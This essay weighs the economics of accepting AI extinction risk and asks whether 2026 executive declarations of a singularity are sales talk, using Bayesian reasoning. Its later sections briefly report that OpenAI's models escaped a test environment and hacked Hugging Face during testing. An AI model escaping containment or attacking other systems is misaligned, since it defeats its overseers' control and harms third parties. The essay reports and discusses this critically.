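The middle column covers the singularity in its strict mathematical sense, where wealth becomes infinite. For the higher values of γ, this adds surprisingly little. If γ is 2, a year of life in America today scores 6 on the model's scale, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years in this model, and people will accept a large risk of death in return for a large cut in the death rate. So if γ is 2 or more, the cures Amodei promises could justify a good deal of danger, but the abundance Altman promises would justify very little.

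*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that when γ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth.

In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, caring more raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. But the model only compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If people could have the same cures later at a lower risk, concern for later generations would be a reason to wait.

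Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot be reduced further. Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of Jones's "The AI Dilemma", added the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code that calculated the best pauses. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases where it was not in the original results.

### Objections and replies

Haggstrom's demand that most of humanity consent first applies to all these calculations. A LessWrong reader similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably decide, but that somebody can still work out the odds to inform the choice. This is a fair defence of calculating the odds, but his paper doesn't propose a way to obtain consent.

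Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He guesses that most people would think an offer of a thousand years of life mad if it carried even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey, and people do accept risky treatment when they are ill. But they may also care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's lives or humanity's survival. Bostrom argues that love for children favours waiting and love for parents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel out, but this argument applies only to relatives who are already alive.

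The fiercest argument was over future people. The LessWrong user habryka compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying, and pointed out that by its logic every earlier generation should have gambled humanity on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sound morality, and that governments act more as if they serve living citizens than everyone who might ever exist. habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. The distinction matters because even a little concern for future people changes the results.

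People who care only about themselves would lose little by waiting much longer than Bostrom's timing model recommends. One reader showed this by rerunning the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

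Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. The same formula applies, but *m*₀ becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and *m*₁ disappears. If that chance is 0.1 percent, an invented figure, the launch should wait until the risk from AI is below 1 percent, which takes about 29 years if the risk starts at 20 percent. This agrees with *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), which argues that delay tends to reduce the total danger if AI is risky compared with everything else, and increase it otherwise. An earlier calculation, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept more.

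Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows *x* to mean the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everybody does. Under that reading, the 97 percent limit would justify killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but anybody who cares about the future should think a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because the killing would leave survivors to carry on.

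Bostrom answered that the first model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It calculates only the effect on life expectancy, and the later models include some of what it omits. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery with a few winners is more unequal than a risk that everyone shares. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, but also reasons not to judge a launch by life expectancy alone. Jones concedes a related point about his own work, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as no better than a 10 percent chance of extinction. He thinks a model that distinguished the two might support more caution.

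Haggstrom calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that others will use. Bostrom states that the analysis supports no particular policy, but then offers a slogan that sounds very much like one. He is also inconsistent about how sure he is, writing in one version of the paper that it "becomes clear" that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, and in the LessWrong version only that it "becomes plausible". Haggstrom worries that somebody like Amodei, whom he suspects of wanting glory more than money, will find in the paper a respectable reason for what he already wants to do.

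### What one day is worth to a funder

A funder can't choose the launch date but might move it slightly. Suppose that $100 million would bring a launch forward by one day (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), and that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths at once, with no wait for clinical trials. At 170,000 deaths a day, the gift would save up to 170,000 lives. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of lives saved is 0.8 × 170,000 = 136,000. That is about $735 per life, less than most estimates of what the best health charities spend to save one.

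Suppose the same money makes the launch slightly more dangerous, perhaps by helping a careless developer. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so a very small extra risk would change the answer.

| Extra risk of extinction | Expected lives lost | Net lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 136,000 | $735 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 127,800 | $780 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 54,000 | $1,850 |
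| 1 in 60,000 | about 136,000 | about 0 | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | −684,000 | – |

No evaluator could detect a difference of 1 in 60,000 in the risk from a superintelligence. A funder who knows only that a gift would bring superintelligence a day sooner therefore can't tell whether the gift would prevent deaths or cause them, even counting only people alive today.

Launching a day sooner adds some risk, because safety researchers lose a day of work. If they are removing 10 percent of a 20 percent risk each year, one day less raises the risk by about 1 in 17,000. That amounts to some 470,000 expected deaths, more than three times the number the earlier launch would prevent. If the risk were only 1 percent to begin with, the lost day would cause about 24,000 expected deaths and the earlier launch would prevent 168,000, so launching sooner would save lives overall. Even a funder who cares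 only about people now alive therefore has to know roughly how dangerous the launch is before paying to hasten it.

By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk from 20 percent to 19 would save 82 million expected lives, as many as bringing the launch forward by 600 days with no added danger. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what that reduction would cost either, but the comparison shows how much more could be spent on safety than on speed before speed became the better investment.

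Research on ageing is another option. On LessWrong, critics complained that Bostrom had put no probability on defeating old age without superintelligence, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people now alive. By preventing deaths, ordinary medicine also reduces the number of people who would die during each day of delay.

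## Whether company claims about the singularity are sales talk

To judge how near or how dangerous superintelligence is, people have to rely heavily on those who sell AI. In 2026 several of these sellers announced that the singularity had begun, and critics answered that this was sales talk. The suspicion is old. Maes compared forecasts with the forecasters' lifespans, Geraci argued that promises of transcendence bring in research money, and forum users thought the Singularity Institute's calculations served its own interests. But far more money now depends on such claims.

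### The declarations of 2026

On 19 May Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, closed the product announcements at Google's annual developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he also said at the conference that full AGI was still a few years off and that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow it.

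This is a claim that the singularity, as Good defined it, has not started, because Good required a superintelligence and Hassabis thinks AI has not yet matched people. His remark about prediction is close to Vinge's idea of the singularity, but he puts the unpredictable period in the future. He also proposed testing for AGI by giving a model only what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

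Altman went further in an episode of the podcast "Relentless" that came out on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, and added that he had been waiting for this his whole life. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) points out that OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Musk had announced the singularity on X a few weeks before Altman, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

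In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman described AI as following an exponential curve with no single turning point. He did not say when the singularity had started. In his June 2025 essay, he had written that humanity was "past the event horizon" but only "close to building digital superintelligence". He thus puts the singularity before superintelligence, whereas Good and Vinge thought a machine more intelligent than people would cause it.

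Clark declared, "The singularity is here," in the Per Jacobsson lecture, an IMF talk he gave in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 477*, the issue of his newsletter that carries the text, that he meant AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge's description of "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

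In the passage Clark quoted, progress speeds up because "greater-than-human intelligence" drives it. Most of Clark's own examples are of AI helping human scientists, which fits the faster progress Vinge predicted better than the cause he gave for it. Good's mechanism is also missing, according to Clark's own chief executive, Amodei. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian summary of that week's proposals, reports Amodei's view that full recursive self-improvement does not exist yet but may soon, meaning that a model builds its successor without human help or understanding, and the successor does the same. Clark and Amodei can both be right only if "singularity" covers an acceleration that people still direct.

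Musk made the boldest claim, and he alone said that Good's condition had been met. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two days later Musk wrote on X, as quoted in the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". A proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years is superhuman work in mathematics, but Good's definition covers all intellectual work. Musk had recently expected to wait longer. Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) quotes Musk's post of 31 August predicting that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

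Around the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman told a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, that the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). He had declared four months earlier that the singularity had arrived, but he still expected the machine that was supposed to cause it to come later.

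### What the sceptics object to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained after Altman's podcast that none of these executives had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions himself. People can still switch AI off, so technology has not escaped human control. They have not merged with machines in the way Kurzweil expects. Current systems also fall far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. By Marcus's count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet about its future abilities.

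He made that count before the run of mathematical results in the autumn, so it may already be out of date. He also notes that companies which had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. That is evidence against Musk's promise of abundance, but an intelligence explosion could still begin inside a few laboratories while ordinary employers were short of staff.

The complaint about definitions is stronger. If an executive does not say what would count against his claim, nobody can prove him wrong, so he risks nothing by making it. Hassabis's test with the 1901 model is better practice because it sets the standard before anyone knows the result. Marcus himself thought "foothills" was the safer word.

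Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between humans and machines on which all the declarations depend. The Week quotes their view that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They think people imagine a mind at work because the systems talk like people, and they blame the Hugging Face hack on OpenAI's poor security. AI's uneven abilities are a good reason to distrust a statement that it has "passed" humans. They are a weaker objection to the singularity hypothesis because, as Chalmers argued, the feedback needs only some ability that amplifies itself. A system that excelled at AI research but failed at everything a child can do might still set off an intelligence explosion.

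The Week also quotes Bostrom, who takes a middle position. He compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing anything unusual. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thinks current AI cannot keep learning from experience. If his comparison is right, there is little reason to trust anyone's announcement of the date.

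Other critics look at who benefits from the idea. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), James O'Sullivan treats talk of superintelligence as a political act that gives authority to the people who build AI and draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Clark's lecture is an example of that authority, since the IMF's guests heard about the future of the world economy from a man whose company sells the technology.

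The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the funding for AI to a family of ideologies they call the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies, five feet square, with accelerationists and effective altruists about an inch apart because they want nearly the same future. Both are some three feet from researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

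The history supports much of Torres's account. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, and Thiel paid for research into safe AI while worrying that the singularity would take too long. Yet the supposedly small difference between the two camps is enormous for a funder, since one wants AI as fast as possible and the other wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Torres's account is also hard to reconcile with the charge of sales talk, because if an ideology motivates these people, they mean what they say.

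### What a motive can show

A salesman has a reason to praise his product whether it is good or bad. His motive therefore can't show that the praise is false, but it can make the praise less informative. The size of this effect comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds a listener should accept after hearing a statement:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

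Suppose "the singularity has begun" means that AI now does most of the work of designing better AI, and a listener gives this a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an executive would announce it with a probability of 90 percent if it were true, and 80 percent if it were false, because the announcement helps his company. Hearing the announcement changes the listener's odds to 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.28, which raises the estimate from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

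The table compares him with two other witnesses. All the figures are invented.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains from the claim makes it | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| An engineer with nothing to gain makes it | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| An executive who would gain from the claim declines to make it | 10% | 20% | 11% |

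The engineer is persuasive because she would rarely say such a thing if it were false. A reluctant executive is also more persuasive than an eager one, so Amodei's statement that full recursive self-improvement does not yet exist deserves more attention than Clark's statement that the singularity exists.

Hearing the claim from more executives adds only a little evidence. If four executives made it independently, each with the same incentives, the listener's estimate of the probability that it is true would reach 29 percent. Marcus thinks Altman was simply copying Musk. To the extent that executives copy one another, four declarations provide little more evidence than one.

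Critics often make the mistake of then lowering their estimate. A listener who gives the executives' words no weight should stay at 20 percent. To go lower, she would need a reason to think that they make the claim more often when it is false. That is possible, since a company might make its grandest claims when business is poor. But Clark's declaration was the most explicit of all, and he gave his lecture when Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast.

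None of this applies to evidence that listeners can check for themselves. Alpöge's employer went public in the same month as his announcement, and the commentator Liv Boeree joked that a question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. But a proof is valid or invalid whatever its author owns. Listeners who discount the executives' testimony under Bayes' rule still have to judge the executives' arguments on their merits.

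### Evidence for the charge

The companies need money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion on developing the Claude 5.5 family of models alone. When Altman spoke in July, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had shut down its video app, Sora, as it cut back on side projects before the sale. By October it had postponed the sale to 2027, according to *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026), which also says that Anthropic's sale was expected in November. About a month before his company was expected to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars, Clark told a room full of bankers that the singularity had begun.

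The timing of these declarations is weaker evidence of sales talk than it seems, because a company that spends billions every year is nearly always raising money or about to. Almost anything its leaders say will come shortly before it raises money. The timing would count as evidence only if the declarations clustered around fundraising more closely than the companies' other statements do, and nobody has shown this.

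The settings of these claims are more telling. Hassabis spoke at the end of a product launch. Altman made his prediction about the smartest thing in the universe as OpenAI and AWS announced a bigger partnership, with up to $25 million in credits for customers who use the new models. On the podcast, he described the visions of unnamed rival companies as "quite terrifying" and promised to prevent them. Clark told his newsletter's readers that in Bangkok he had concentrated on the benefits of AI, and that he would write more about the risks in later issues. He warned the Bangkok audience of "potentially great peril" but said much more about what they stood to gain.

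Rzeczpospolita's *„Czekałem na to całe życie”. Altman twierdzi, że AI przekroczyła granicę*, a Polish report, adds a competitive motive. If governments come to believe that superintelligence is near, they may hinder rivals who give their models away, and the largest companies will look more attractive to investors. Amodei's proposals offer a test of this suspicion. According to Portfolio, he wants compulsory audits and a public authority that could stop a company from training or releasing a model even when the authority had found no immediate danger. The audits fit the suspicion, because a big company can afford them more easily than a small one. But the authority could also stop Anthropic, and no company would ask for that only to hinder its smaller competitors.

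Musk's record of predictions is better evidence than guesses about his motives. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus regards Musk's August 2026 prediction as the same one with a new date, though the wording differs slightly. A record of premature announcements directly shows how likely someone is to make a claim when it is false, and a listener can use that likelihood in Bayes' rule without knowing whether Musk was selling shares, hoping for the best or bad at forecasting.

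### Evidence that they mean it

Several of these people held their beliefs before they stood to make much money from them. Clark gave up journalism for OpenAI in 2016, when it was a nonprofit with no product. Legg was arguing about superintelligence on Yudkowsky's blog in 2008, before he co-founded DeepMind. Neither Good nor Vinge had an AI company to promote.

These facts are evidence of sincere belief in the general idea of a singularity, but the 2026 declarations were about its arrival. Altman recalled that ten years ago he and his colleagues discussed the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way". A man who has waited for something his whole life is also not the ideal judge of whether it has come, because hope can lead to motivated reasoning as easily as money can.

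Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than early beliefs, because someone who did not believe in the danger would be less likely to make them. OpenAI's September pause in training was one such sacrifice. Later that month, the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

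Shapira's podcast *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* has a segment whose title raises the question of whether the pause was "just PR". The only evidence that the pause was costly is OpenAI's own word, and the delay was short, since a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A car maker would hold back a model with faulty brakes even if it didn't believe that cars were about to transform the world. The delays are decent evidence that OpenAI worries about how its models behave, but they offer hardly any support for Altman's statement that the singularity is here.

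People who leave a company give up their salaries and some of their influence, so their testimony should be less suspect. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that AI developers themselves believe the technology could destroy humanity by the end of the decade, according to Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zeka kıyamet senaryoları gerçekçi değil, 2030'da dünyanın sonu gelmeyecek*. His account bears directly on whether such claims are sales talk, because he worked with the people whose beliefs he describes. Someone who made these claims only to help the company would be unlikely to keep making them after resigning. Still, Coxon formed his views among the same people and from much of the same evidence, so they don't independently confirm that the developers are right.

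The executives also contradict one another in ways that a shared pitch would have avoided. Musk greeted superintelligence on the strength of a proof by an AI that competes with his own company's model. Hassabis spoke of foothills when he could have made a stronger claim. When Altman called for limits on superintelligence in November, he admitted in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

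Most of the people accused of not believing their own claims therefore seem to believe them. But their sincerity does not make those claims good evidence. A sincere enthusiast who would see the singularity in almost any good year for AI is as uninformative as a salesman who would announce it anyway, because each is nearly as likely to make the claim if it is false as if it is true.

### The critics have interests too

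Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". According to the Bulgarian report *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030* (Стандарт, 2026), he told CBS News in September that people in the industry who warn of catastrophe must have hidden motives, perhaps political ones or a wish for attention. Nvidia was then the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion according to Ekonomist. When the interviewer asked about his own commercial interests, Huang replied that a company's success depends on selling safe products.

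Huang's statements over the year closely match the interests of Nvidia, which, as a company that sells chips, does best if customers think AI is very powerful and governments think it is harmless. In March he said, "I think we've achieved AGI," but *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) shows how little he meant by it. His interviewer had defined AGI as a system that could build a company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang pointed out that the company would not have to last. He put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. In September he announced on X that AGI had arrived, in a post about a model that OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). Later that month he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang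 said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

That does not refute Huang, just as it did not refute Altman. *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of a conference appearance, reports his reasons. He listed failed forecasts, such as the replacement of all radiologists within five years, which are fair evidence about the forecasters. He also argued that recursive self-improvement is a set of sensible engineering methods, which a company can use internally because it has to test a product before releasing it. But OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so testing before release would not have prevented the best-known accident of the year. Nor can anyone defend a risk estimate of exactly zero, because under Bayes'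 rule no evidence could ever raise it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, replied to Musk's November post that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, stands to gain if investors lose faith in today's language models, but his comparison is easy to check. It weakens Musk's claim if superintelligence includes practical skills, but less so under Good's definition, which concerns intellectual activities.

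Marcus sells newsletter subscriptions and has built much of his reputation on doubting generative AI, which he suggested in 2023 might turn out to be "a dud". He would very probably deny that the singularity had begun even if it had. If there is a 95 percent chance that he would deny the claim were it false, and an 85 percent chance were it true, his denial lowers the listener's estimate from 20 percent to 18. The executive's announcement raised it by about as little. Marcus's offers to bet count for more than his opinions. He twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against Musk's forecasts, and says that Musk never responded.

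Marcus also argues, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that people who warned of imminent AGI in order to slow it down gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they had to have the technology. If he is right, even sincere warnings can work like advertisements. That is a good reason to word them carefully, but a warning can help the companies and still be correct.

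People who warn of disaster also need money. In *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, a livestream from the podcast *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira attacked Marcus's 2022 predictions about AGI and also asked viewers for donations (Shapira, 2026). People on every side have a stake in the debate, because people seldom spend years on a subject without getting money, status or a sense of purpose from it. Rejecting everyone with a stake would therefore leave hardly anyone to listen to.

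### A sceptical case that leaves motives out

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to doubt company claims about the singularity even if every executive is honest. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it affects the world will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones.

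This account fits the year's evidence better than either "the singularity is here" or "it is all hype". It explains how a Riemann proof and a wave of rehiring could come in the same year, because anyone with the right training can check a proof, while most jobs consist largely of work that is harder to check. The account is also testable. Kapoor and his co-authors would have to revise their view if AI began to do as well on open-ended research as on mathematics, or if hospitals and ministries changed as fast as software companies have.

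Their argument is weakest on the automation of AI research, which is the strongest part of the singularity hypothesis. They take this possibility seriously, without assuming that it would end in superintelligence. But an AI laboratory is a small organisation whose staff are eager to use the newest model, so slow institutions may do little to delay progress inside it. Progress could still be delayed by the open-ended part of research, such as choosing which question to ask and noticing when a good score means nothing. The models in Epoch AI's test failed at this kind of work.
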